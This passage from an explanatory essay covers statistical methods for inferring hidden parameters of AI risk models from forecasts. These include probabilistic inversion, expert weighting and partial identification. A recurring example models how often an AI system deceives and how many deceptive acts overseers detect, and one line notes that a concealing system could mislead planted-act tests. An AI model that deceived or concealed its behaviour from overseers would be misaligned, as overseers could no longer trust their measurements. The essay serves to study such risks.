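The conflict arises because, in this model, a detected rate of 10% is possible only if overseers catch every deceptive act (d = 100%). Anyone who gives that rate a 10% chance must therefore give at least a 10% chance to d = 100%, and at most 90% to d = 10%.

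For these forecasts, iterative proportional fitting ends up alternating between two distributions instead of converging, so the distribution the analyst reports depends on when the calculation stops.

| World | Iterative fitting, stopped after the forecast of r | Iterative fitting, stopped after the forecast of d | PARFUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1%, d = 10% | 20% | 21.1% | 20.6% |
| q = 1%, d = 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
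| q = 10%, d = 10% | 70% | 73.9% | 71.9% |
| q = 10%, d = 100% | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |

PARFUM puts the chance of d = 10% at 92.5%, halfway between the 95% that forecasters gave and the 90% that their other forecast allows. Du and colleagues show that PARFUM's fixed points minimise a measure of the conflict, and that its value indicates how infeasible the forecasts are.

A better compromise can still produce an untrustworthy answer. All three columns show about an 80% chance that q is 10% and rule out the world where deception is rare and overseers catch everything, though no forecaster expressed either view. An analyst who looked only at the final distribution could mistake a contradiction between two forecasts for strong evidence of frequent deception, so analysts should always report how well the result reproduces each forecast.

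One possible cause is that forecasters answered the two questions on different days without noticing the connection. If so, they will probably want to revise one of their numbers once the analyst points it out.

The forecasters may also be right and the model wrong. The deception model assumes that overseers raise no false alarms. Forecasters who expect a detected rate of 10%, mostly from false alarms, can also give a 95% chance of poor detection without contradicting themselves. The model also allows only two values each for q and d. If a system deceived on 20% of tasks and overseers caught half of those acts, the detected rate would again be 10%. In both cases the analyst should change the model rather than press the forecasters to revise their numbers, which would remove useful information.

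A study of Dutch chicken processing used this kind of conflict to test a model. As Jozwiak (2008) describes it, the model tracks the number of *Campylobacter* bacteria on the outside of a chicken, where they can arrive from its intestines or surroundings. The model's parameters are transfer coefficients, so the experts estimated quantities that the model could predict, as in the nuclear study. In *Probabilistic inversion for chicken processing lines*, Cooke, Nauta and colleagues (2006) combined the experts' distributions, inverted them and proposed using the outcome to validate or criticise the model.

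Du and colleagues report that, for each of three phases (scalding, defeathering and evisceration), analysts drew 50,000 sets of coefficients and tried to match the experts' percentiles for six quantities. They stopped after 50 rounds because further rounds brought no significant improvement. Neither method matched all the percentiles. Iterative proportional fitting matched the sixth quantity perfectly, but only because each round ended with it. After also trying larger samples, the analysts concluded that the experts' assessments did not really fit the model.

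The expert panel's scores make it less likely that the conflict came from mixing several people's views. In *A Structured Expert Judgment Study for a Model of Campylobacter Transmission*, Van der Fels-Klerx, Cooke and colleagues (2006) chose a combination that weighted twelve experts by their performance. In a later list of such studies, this combination has exactly the same scores as the best single expert, which suggests that one person received all the weight. If so, the model conflicted with a single expert's answers, though the study can't show whether the model or the expert was wrong.

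Such conflicts are common. Du and colleagues write that probabilistic inversions are typically infeasible in practice. One exception is *Attribution of Foodborne Pathogens Using Structured Expert Elicitation*, in which Havelaar, Vargas Galindo and colleagues inverted the judgments of 16 experts about the sources of food-borne illness and got good fits for most pathogens. However, a good fit only weakly supports a model, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any set of forecasts.

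### Pooling several forecasters

When several people forecast the same observables, the analyst can average their forecasts and invert the result, or invert each person's forecasts and average the answers. *Expert judgement*, by Goossens and Cooke, describes a 15-step protocol for structured expert studies that averages first, combining the experts at step 11 and inverting at step 14.

For one observable, averaging the forecasts before inverting gives the same result as inverting each forecast and then averaging, if the starting distribution and the weights are the same, because the inversion formula only multiplies by the forecast. With several observables, the two results can differ. Averaging the separate inversions still reproduces the average forecasts, but the result may not be the solution that changes the starting distribution least.

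Averaging first can also hide a conflict. Suppose one forecaster gives 20%, 70% and 10% for the three detected rates and a 95% chance that d is 10%, which is infeasible. Another gives the same forecast of r and a 60% chance that d is 10%. The average chance that d is 10% is then 77.5%, which the model can reproduce, so the analyst would not learn that the first forecaster's answers contradict the model. Checking each person's forecasts separately would reveal the conflict.

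Combining forecasts can also create a conflict when each forecaster is consistent. Anna gives 20%, 70% and 10% for r and a 60% chance that d is 10%. Ben gives 20%, 75% and 5% for r and a 95% chance that d is 10%. The model can reproduce each person's answers, and any average that gives Anna the same weight on both questions. But an analyst who considers Anna the expert on detected rates and Ben the expert on overseers might combine Anna's forecast for r with Ben's for d, which is the infeasible pair from before. The same conflict can arise from taking the median answer to each question separately, or from collecting forecasts from different platforms.

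### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Weighting forecasters equally is simple, but it ignores that some are better than others. Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by how well they answer *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, by Cooke and Goossens, describes the model and reviews 45 expert panels.

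An expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in the four resulting intervals. Call these expected shares p, and let s be the shares that actually occur across N seed questions. The size of the mismatch is

2N · I(s | p)

where I is relative information. The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert with accurate percentiles would do at least this badly by chance, assuming that the questions are independent. Statisticians approximate this probability with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

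For example, suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, with no true value in the bottom interval, five in the next, four in the third and one in the top. The calibration score is about 0.68. If the counts are instead three, two, three and two, half the true values lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them, and the score is about 0.014.

An expert could become well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also measures how concentrated each expert's distributions are. The *information score* is the distributions' average information relative to a flat background distribution. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and is zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. Calibration usually affects the weight more than information does, because calibration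 scores can differ between experts by a factor of a thousand, while information scores rarely differ more than a few-fold.

The performance-weighted combination scored better than both the equal-weight combination and the best single expert in 27 of the 45 panels. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert, so the two forecasts were identical. The equal-weight combination scored best in only one panel, and the best single expert in two.

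These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the method. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that forecasting methods do better on the data used to set them up than on fresh data. They also found cases where a different measure would favour equal weights. In a study of office rents, the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the true values, but the classical model does not score how close medians are to the true values.

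Performance weighting would be hard to apply to AI risk. An analyst can find plenty of seed questions about benchmarks, but many depend on the same trend, so one unexpected acceleration could leave most forecasters with calibration scores close to zero. Seed questions also need to resemble the questions of interest. Cooke and Goossens report that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field. Similarly, someone who forecasts coding scores well may be no better than others at forecasting how many deceptive acts overseers will catch.

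### How observables move together

Separate forecasts of two events don't determine how likely both are to happen. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance that developer A will report a serious case of deception next year, and the same for developer B. The chance that both will report one could be anything from zero to 10%. It is 1% if the events are independent, and 10% if they always occur together, as might happen if both resulted from a flaw in a shared training method.

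Inversion fills this gap with whatever dependence the analyst built into the risk model and the starting distribution. If the analyst assumed that the developers' systems have unrelated propensities, matching the two separate forecasts will not connect them. Goossens and Cooke therefore advise analysts to identify in advance which quantities are likely to depend strongly on one another, and to ask experts about that dependence.

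A forecast of a combined quantity can supply the missing information. In the example, a 19% chance that at least one developer reports a case implies that the events are independent, while a 10% chance implies that they always occur together. Du and colleagues tested a similar idea with two artificial quantities whose correlation was 0.5. They re-weighted 10,000 draws to match three percentiles of each quantity and three percentiles that the sum would have if the quantities were independent. The correlation fell to 0.20, or to 0.14 with seven percentiles.

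Many separate forecasts can also reveal how the hidden parameters are related, if each observable depends on them in a different way. Shi and Estep simulated a radioactive decay model with two hidden parameters. The true distribution of these parameters had two clusters, and in one cluster the parameters were correlated. Their method was given only the separate distribution of each output, for up to twelve outputs. Using seven outputs instead of one noticeably improved the estimate, but going from seven to twelve added little. The seven also worked better than another set of seven that were mostly close to zero. An analyst choosing forecasting questions should therefore look for observables that respond differently to the hidden parameters, since several questions about near-identical benchmarks would add little.

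### An application to Antarctic ice loss

Climate scientists face a similar problem with the Antarctic ice sheet. They have few observations of rapid ice loss, their models contain parameters that nobody can measure directly, and experts disagree. The inversion by Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke in *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* grew out of papers that Oppenheimer and Little published in 2013 on including ice loss more consistently in sea-level projections, according to Princeton University's *New tool puts a consistent value on experts' uncertainty on climate change* (2016).

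Fuller, Wong and Keller (2017), in *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet*, give a detailed example with a simple ice-sheet model. Two of the model's 15 uncertain parameters set the temperature at which rapid disintegration starts and how fast it proceeds. The observable is Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise by 2100, for which an earlier study's expert assessment implied a range of 128 to 619 millimetres. That study did not specify how likely different values within the range were, so Fuller and colleagues tried three interpretations. One treated all values in the range as equally likely, one used a bell curve with 95% of its probability in the range, and one used a lopsided curve that favoured lower values.

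They inverted each version, then repeated the analysis with added observations, including modern measurements and estimates of the ice sheet's size in the distant past. The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles for the version with equally likely values. Temperatures are changes in the global average.

| Information used | Temperature at which rapid loss starts | Sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100 |
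|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | −2.0 to 7.1 °C | not reported |
| Expert range only | −0.4 to 6.6 °C | 0.15 to 0.59 m |
| Observations only | 1.5 to 7.0 °C | 0.03 to 0.75 m |
| Both | 1.8 to 5.6 °C | 0.15 to 0.58 m |

The expert range and the observations together narrowed the estimate of the temperature threshold more than either did alone. But the observations hardly changed the sea-level projection once the expert range was included, so the final projection largely reflects expert judgment. The observations also did little to narrow the estimated speed of disintegration.

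How the analysts interpreted the expert range also affected the results. When they used that range alone, the 95th percentile for sea-level rise was 0.59 metres if all values were equally likely and 0.48 metres under the lopsided curve. That difference would matter to someone planning a sea wall, and it comes entirely from how the analysts read two published numbers. Asking the experts for percentiles would have avoided the need to guess.

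Fuller and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo rather than iterative proportional fitting. This method explores the parameter settings in a long random walk and spends more time on the more probable ones. Each walk had five million steps and took about 30 hours. They entered the expert assessment as a likelihood, so they did not expect the result to match it exactly. When the assessment was a bell curve, the input had a mean of 0.37 metres and a 90% range of 0.17 to 0.58, and the result had a mean of 0.35 and a range of 0.14 to 0.55. For the version with equally likely values, they corrected the sample afterwards, and it then matched the input almost exactly.

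All three versions came from a single assessment, so the study did not have to reconcile experts who disagreed. Fuller and colleagues suggest iterative proportional fitting for that task, but warn that the experts' assessments may be infeasible.

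## What forecasts can determine and what they leave open

A risk model may match every forecast exactly and still leave the hidden parameters largely undetermined. Re-weighting always produces a single distribution, which doesn't show how much of it came from the forecasts and how much from the analyst's starting distribution. To find out, the analyst has to compare all the distributions that fit the forecasts and see where they agree.

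### Identifiable parameters and identified sets

A parameter is *identifiable* if perfect knowledge of the observables would determine its value. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) gives a test that checks whether all the settings that would produce exactly the same data also give the same value for the quantity of interest. If two of them give different values, more data of the same kind cannot determine which is correct. The test applies to one quantity at a time, so the data may determine the parameter that a decision depends on even if most of the model's other parameters remain undetermined.

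In the deception model, suppose reviewers establish that the detected rate r is exactly 1%. The deception rate q could be 1%, with every deceptive act detected, or 10%, with one in ten detected. Reviewing more tasks would not distinguish these cases, because both produce the same r. Distinguishing them requires a different kind of evidence, such as a test with planted deceptive acts that measures d, the share detected.

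Some parameters are identifiable in principle, but realistic data do not distinguish well between their possible values. If overseers catch every deceptive act, r equals q, and counting detected acts over enough tasks will reveal q. But in 10,000 tasks, the expected count is 100 if q = 1% and 110 if q = 1.1%, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 10. More data helps in this case, because in a million tasks the expected counts are 10,000 and 11,000, and chance typically moves them by only about 100.

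Forecasts can have the same weakness, and collecting more of them may not fix it. Suppose the chance of a newspaper story about AI deception next month is 29% if q is 1% and 30% if q is 10%. A forecaster who assigns probability p to q = 10% and the rest to q = 1% should then forecast 29% plus p times one percentage point. A forecast of 29% would imply that p is zero and a forecast of 30% that p is 100%, so forecasts rounded to whole percentages give the analyst no useful information about q. Butler and colleagues prefer observables whose probabilities change clearly with the parameters, because useful inference is otherwise almost impossible.

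Observables may also limit a parameter to a range. If r is 1% and overseers catch at least 10% of deceptive acts, q must lie between 1% and 10%. Economists call this *partial identification*, and they call the remaining possible values the *identified set*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. He considers identification problems often the bigger difficulty. Stronger assumptions can narrow the set. Assuming that overseers catch at least half of deceptive acts puts q between 1% and 2%, but people who doubt that assumption have no reason to accept the narrower range.

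### The range behind the 45%

When the only forecast gave probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% that the detected rate r is 0.1%, 1% and 10%, inversion gave a 45% chance that q is 10%. That forecast fixes the probability that q is 10% and overseers catch everything at 10%, but the 70% can be divided in any proportion between the two worlds where r is 1%.

Let c be the part of that 70% that goes to the world where q and d are both 10%. Then

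P(q = 10%) = 10% + c, where c can be anything from 0 to 70%

The probability that q is 10% can therefore be anything from 10% to 80%, and every value in that range reproduces the forecast exactly. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls this a *sharp* region, meaning that it contains no values excluded by the evidence and assumptions. A range of 0 to 90% would also contain the true value, but it would include some that are excluded.

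The 45% came from the starting distribution, which gave the two worlds with r = 1% equal probability. With the same forecasters and risk model, an analyst who started by thinking the world with q = 10% four times as likely as the other would get a c of 56% and an answer of 66%.

Inversion moves probability only between parameter settings that predict different observables. In geometric terms, Jiang and colleagues explain that the method re-weights the starting distribution only in the directions in which the observable varies. They also point out that a well-chosen starting distribution can produce any solution. An analyst can therefore explore the identified set by changing the starting distribution, but trying only two or three similar ones will make the answer look more certain than it is.

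For a single observable, the analyst can calculate the limits directly. Let h(x) be any feature of a setting x, such as its rate of undetected deception. The average of h over the hidden parameters must lie between

Σ f(y) × (smallest h among settings that give y)

and

Σ f(y) × (largest h among settings that give y)

where f(y) is the forecast probability of outcome y. The rate of undetected deception is 0.9% if r is 0.1%, zero if r is 10%, and either zero or 9% if r is 1%. The average is therefore between 0.18% and 6.48% of tasks. The 3.3% that inversion gave is the midpoint of a range whose ends differ by a factor of 36. With several forecasts, an analyst can find the limits by linear programming, a standard method of finding the largest and smallest values of a total under constraints. Here it searches the sample weights that fit every forecast.

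Even these limits depend on which possible worlds the model includes. If q and d could each take any value up to 100%, a detected rate of 0.1% might come from a system that deceives on half its tasks while its overseers catch one act in 500. The probability that q is at least 10% could then be as high as 100%. It still can't be below 10%, because overseers who raise no false alarms can't detect deception on 10% of tasks unless it happens on at least 10% of them. A count of detected acts can therefore establish that deception is common, but establishing that it is rare also requires evidence about d. The forecast of planted acts supplied such evidence in the four-world model and fixed the probability at 50%, though a system that conceals its behaviour could make that evidence misleading.

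### Repeated events and de Finetti's theorem

In one famous case, forecasts of observable events fully determine a distribution over a hidden rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that overseers catch every deceptive act, so anyone can see whether a system deceived on a given task. A forecaster considers an unlimited series of such tasks and regards them as *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of any pattern of outcomes depends on how many tasks involve deception, not on their order.

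The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that such a forecaster must be reasoning, knowingly or not, as if the system had a fixed but unknown rate q. The probability that k particular tasks involve deception and n − k others do not is

E[q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)]

where E is the average over a distribution for q. Only one distribution for q gives all the right probabilities. Someone who forecasts nothing but observable events has therefore committed to a complete distribution over the hidden rate, and an analyst could recover it without any starting distribution.

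However, the theorem requires forecasts for an unlimited number of tasks. The probability that the first k tasks all involve deception is E[q^k], the kth *moment* of the distribution. The probabilities of all other patterns follow by subtraction. For example, the probability of deception on the first task but not the second is E[q] − E[q²]. Forecasts about n tasks therefore determine only the first n moments.

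A forecast for a single task determines only the forecaster's average estimate of q. Suppose one forecaster is certain that q is 5%, while another thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50% and otherwise expects no deception. Both give a 5% chance of deception on the next task. For deception on both of the next two tasks, the first forecaster gives 5% × 5% = 0.25%, and the second gives 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%. Over 100 tasks, the first forecaster gives a 99.4% chance of at least one deceptive act, and the second gives 10%.

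A conditional forecast adds the second moment. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of deception on one task, and a 24% chance of deception on a second task if it happens on the first. Then E[q] is 5%, and E[q²] is 5% × 24% = 1.2%. To get a whole distribution from two moments, the analyst has to assume a shape. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two numbers, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and the chance of a second event after a first is (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). Setting these equal to 5% and 24% gives a + b = 4, so a = 0.2 and b = 3.8.

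Other shapes fit the two forecasts equally well.

| Distribution over q | First task | Second task, given the first | Third task, given the first two | Chance that q is 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.2, 3.8) | 5% | 24% | 37% | 0.8% |
| 79% chance of zero, 21% chance of 24% | 5% | 24% | 24% | 0% |
| 95.5% chance of 2.9%, 4.5% chance of 50% | 5% | 24% | 47% | 4.5% |

Under the Beta shape, the chance that a system deceives half the time is 0.8%. The two forecasts are consistent with any chance from zero to about 4.5%, and the last two rows of the table reach those limits. A forecast for a third task would help distinguish the shapes, but the forecaster would have to imagine two deceptive acts in a row, an event they consider 1.2% likely and may not have thought much about.

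Exchangeability can also fail. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of deception on the first task but only a 2% chance on the second if it happens on the first. Then E[q²] would be 0.1%, which is less than the square of the average, 0.25%. No distribution of q allows this, so the forecasts are infeasible under the model. The forecaster may still be reasonable, because a developer that catches its system deceiving will probably try to fix it. In that case the order of events matters, and the system has no fixed rate to infer.

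### Inferring beliefs about AI from interest rates

Economists have tried to infer beliefs about transformative AI from the real interest rate (the interest rate after inflation), which anyone can look up. They use a model of how people save to infer investors' probabilities from bond prices, rather than asking investors for forecasts.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, begin with a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

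R = ρ + g/σ

R is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between periods, and ρ measures how heavily they discount the future. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so interest rates must be higher to attract savings. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

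People who expect to be dead also have little reason to save. In this formula, a risk of extinction raises ρ, and so it raises the interest rate just as growth does. Let x be the annual chance of extinction, and keep the other figures. For small values of x, the rule becomes approximately

R = 1% + x + g

Suppose the long-term real rate is 4%. Then x + g must be 3%. Investors may expect steady growth of 3% and no risk of extinction, or no growth and a 3% annual chance of extinction, which adds up to about 60% over 30 years. Any combination between these also fits, and measuring R more accurately would not narrow the choice.

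A low rate is still informative because it limits both terms at once. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out this argument in a January 2023 forum post. They observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The argument holds however investors divide their expectations between growth and extinction. But it depends on investors being well informed, and the low rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they are.

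Uncertainty about growth weakens the limit somewhat, because people save more when the future is less certain. Under one common assumption about growth, the formula gains the term −V/(2σ²), where V is the variance of growth. With the figures above, investors who expect 5% growth would then accept a real rate of 2% only if they thought growth had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points.

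Other assumptions change the conclusion more. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues note that the prospect of well-behaved AI would then leave the real rate unchanged, while the prospect of extinction would still raise it. A jump in rates would therefore be a sign of extinction risk under that model, whereas under the Ramsey rule it could reflect either prospect. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes another possible cause of higher rates. If wealthier households will control more of the AI labour that replaces human workers, people will compete for wealth before that labour arrives, which raises interest rates substantially.

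Belief in "doom", or extinction, is even harder to separate from belief in "bliss", a world of such abundance that nobody lacks anything. An extra dollar is worthless to its owner in both worlds, so the model in *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) gives the two beliefs identical effects on the price of every asset. An analyst would need evidence other than asset prices to tell whether investors fear AI or have very high hopes for it.

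### What bond markets did when AI news arrived

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using data that included surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real rates, as the Ramsey rule implies. Higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth, but the periods in those data overlap, so the evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests. These tests did not concern AI directly.

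*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a later version of the same research with new estimates, examines US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

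The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer. This makes a coincidence less likely, though the statistical evidence is mixed. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the average fall across all releases was significant over 15 trading days either side of the release, but not over 30.

Under a simplified model, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some of each. "Extreme" here covers both extinction and limitless abundance. The two figures are the ends of a line, because the model assumes a risk aversion of 2, which makes a change in growth count twice as much as an equal change in the chance of an extreme outcome:

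2 × (fall in growth) + (fall in extreme chance) = 0.098

A second observable, the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds, ruled out one end of this line. An extreme outcome makes both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone should leave the ratio the same. The ratio did change for bonds with longer maturities, so if the asset-pricing model is right, something other than the chance of an extreme outcome must have changed. The ratio still doesn't show whether the extreme outcome would be extinction or abundance, since both cancel out of it.

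Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes in belief surprisingly large and consider explanations outside the simplified model. AI might shift wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds, so that they expect to consume less even though the economy grows faster. It might enrich households that save a large share of their income, which would increase demand for bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although there is little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US default. In the first two explanations, yields fall because investors expect AI to succeed. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, so it remains unclear even whether investors came to expect faster or slower growth.

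A later study gives reason not to treat the overall level of interest rates as a measure of expectations about AI. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026) examines the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and some economists attribute part of this to AI. But when the changes in the three-day windows around AI news are added up, the natural rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on which of four estimates is used. Christensen and Rudebusch, who call the rise a puzzle, attribute about a fifth of it to news about government borrowing and none to news about monetary policy.

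This result is not fully independent of the earlier one, because its AI dates come from the same line of research. It also measures only changes within the windows, so gradual changes of view about AI could still have raised rates. But if an analyst had put the one-point rise into the Ramsey rule and solved for expected growth from AI, the answer would have been precise but almost unsupported by evidence from the days when AI news arrived.

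### Reporting one distribution or the whole range

Researchers disagree about what to publish when the evidence is consistent with a range of answers. Manski argues for publishing the range. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on strong, poorly supported assumptions, and he blames incentives, since scientists reward strong findings and the public rewards simple answers. Some researchers invoke Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory, to justify choosing one theory among several that fit the evidence. Manski replies that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler theories are more likely to be true, and that nobody has shown that choosing them leads to better decisions. The same reply applies to reporting only the solution closest to the starting distribution.

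*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reaches a similar view from the history of two relationships in economics, one of which links inflation to the state of the economy. Each generation's estimates depended on an assumption that the next generation relaxed. The paper recommends the econometrician Elie Tamer's proposal of "a menu of estimates", each with its own assumptions. For the deception model, such a menu might look like this.

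| What the analyst accepts, besides the risk model and the forecast of r | Probability that q is 10% |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 10% to 80% |
| Neither world with r = 1% is more than four times as likely as the other | 24% to 66% |
| The two worlds with r = 1% are equally likely | 45% |
| The forecast of planted acts, and that overseers catch planted and real acts equally often | 50% |

The menu shows what each assumption contributes. Going from the 10%–80% range to 45% uses no information about the AI system, while the 50% figure depends on a testable claim about overseers.

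*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes supplementing the usual single probability of AI catastrophe with two numbers. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. In Lohn's example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, and the Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars.

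The deception model has the same structure. The forecast assigns 10% to frequent deception and 20% to rare deception, and leaves 70% uncommitted. The claim that q is 10% therefore has a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 80%, which are the two ends of the identified set. Lohn also gives a formula for turning such figures back into a single probability, which divides the support for a claim by the total support for and against it. Here that gives 10/30, or about 33%, whereas splitting the uncommitted 70% evenly gives 45%. Each result depends on a rule for handling the uncommitted share, and the forecast provides no basis for choosing between the two rules.

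Separating support from ignorance could clarify some disputes. Lohn considers two groups who put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and 25%. Both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the first group thought it had substantial evidence against catastrophe and the second thought it had almost no evidence either way. Readers can't tell from a forecast of 25% alone whether the forecaster has a firm view of the odds or is mostly ignorant.

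The numbers become less reliable when an analyst combines several people's judgments. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, a standard rule gives 4.2%. Lohn acknowledges that the various combination rules can give strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility aren't always limits on a probability. Experts would also have to put a number on their own ignorance, which is another direct question whose answer nobody can check. The 10% and 80% in the deception model avoid this problem because they follow from a forecast of an observable event, although they depend on the model being right.

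There are also good reasons to report a single distribution. An analyst often knows something about how to divide the uncommitted 70%, perhaps from past audits of the overseers, and reporting only a range discards that knowledge. For many hidden parameters, the range would also be too wide to be useful. And people who have to act need some way to weigh the possibilities.

How much the choice matters depends on the decision. Suppose frequent deception (q = 10%) would cost a developer $10 million, a q of 1% would cost nothing, and extra safeguards would prevent the whole loss. The expected loss is $1 million if the probability of frequent deception is 10%, the lowest in the range, and $8 million if it is 80%, the highest. Safeguards are worth buying at every probability in the range if they cost less than $1 million, and at none if they cost more than $8 million.

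Between those prices, the choice depends on the decision rule. A developer who uses the single figure of 45% would pay up to $4.5 million, while one who prepares for the worst case in the range would pay up to $8 million. Manski argues that planners can make coherent decisions without first settling on one theory. One well-known way is to minimise the largest possible regret, the gap between the chosen option and the one that would have been best. That rule also gives a limit of $4.5 million here, because 45% happens to be the midpoint of the range. If the safeguards cost $6 million, the developer would do well to pay for the test with planted acts before debating rules, because the right choice depends on how many deceptive acts the overseers miss.

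## Current AI risk models and the errors they pass on

The deception model is small enough to work through by hand. The most detailed published AI risk models are much larger, and their builders run them forwards, from parameters to outcomes. SaferAI has built nine, all about people who use AI in cyberattacks. None has a parameter for an AI system's own propensities, so they can't be used to estimate how often a system deceives. But they show what an analyst would have to work with when inverting a realistic model, and how errors in the model could carry over into the inferred parameters.

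### One ransomware model, from scenario to baseline

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's six-step method to the nine models. The team first chose scenarios. Types of attacker, target and attack can be combined in hundreds of ways, so the team kept the combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change if attackers used AI. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom.

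The next step is to split the scenario into factors:

expected annual harm = groups × attempts per group × P(success) × harm per success

The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each stage of the attack, because the attackers must complete every stage. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The team then estimated a baseline for each factor, meaning its value if attackers got no significant help from AI.

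| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | Re-estimated for AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | Yes |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% | Yes |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| Finding the important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% | No |
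| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% | Yes |
| Gathering data | 75% | 90% | 95% | No |
| Keeping control of the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% | No |
| Getting the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% | No |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| Getting the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% | Yes |

Some of these numbers rest on long chains of assumptions. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with about 700 affiliates of ransomware services and assumed that roughly 200 were groups of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in by exploiting a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups.

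At the most likely values, the groups make 2,000 attempts a year. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages up to encryption gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success, so the groups succeed against 128 companies, of which about 38 pay. If each pays $100,000, roughly the average ransom that these groups seek, the total is $3.8 million a year, not counting the victims' recovery costs. This calculation is rough because the most likely value of a lopsided distribution can be well below its average. The full model therefore uses whole distributions.

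### How AI enters the model

The fourth step is to choose indicators of AI capability, and the fifth is to map them to the factors. The team used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards.

For the ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts considered five tasks from each benchmark. They assumed that a given task was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had full access to that AI. Each answer consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. With ten factors and five tasks per factor, each expert gave 50 answers, once before a group discussion and again after it.

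The ten factors were the eight marked "yes" in the table, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. So almost everything AI changes in this model is a direct expert judgment about a quantity nobody has measured. To save effort, the team left four stages at their baseline because their success rates were already at least 85%. At the most likely values, those four stages alone limit the chance of reaching encryption in the model to about 59%, however capable the AI is.

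The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation in which each draw takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. The model is structured as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. Such a network could in principle support the updating on new evidence that Jackson and colleagues describe.

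In seven of the nine models, the risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with an AI able to do every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and the October 2025 setting is now more than a year old.

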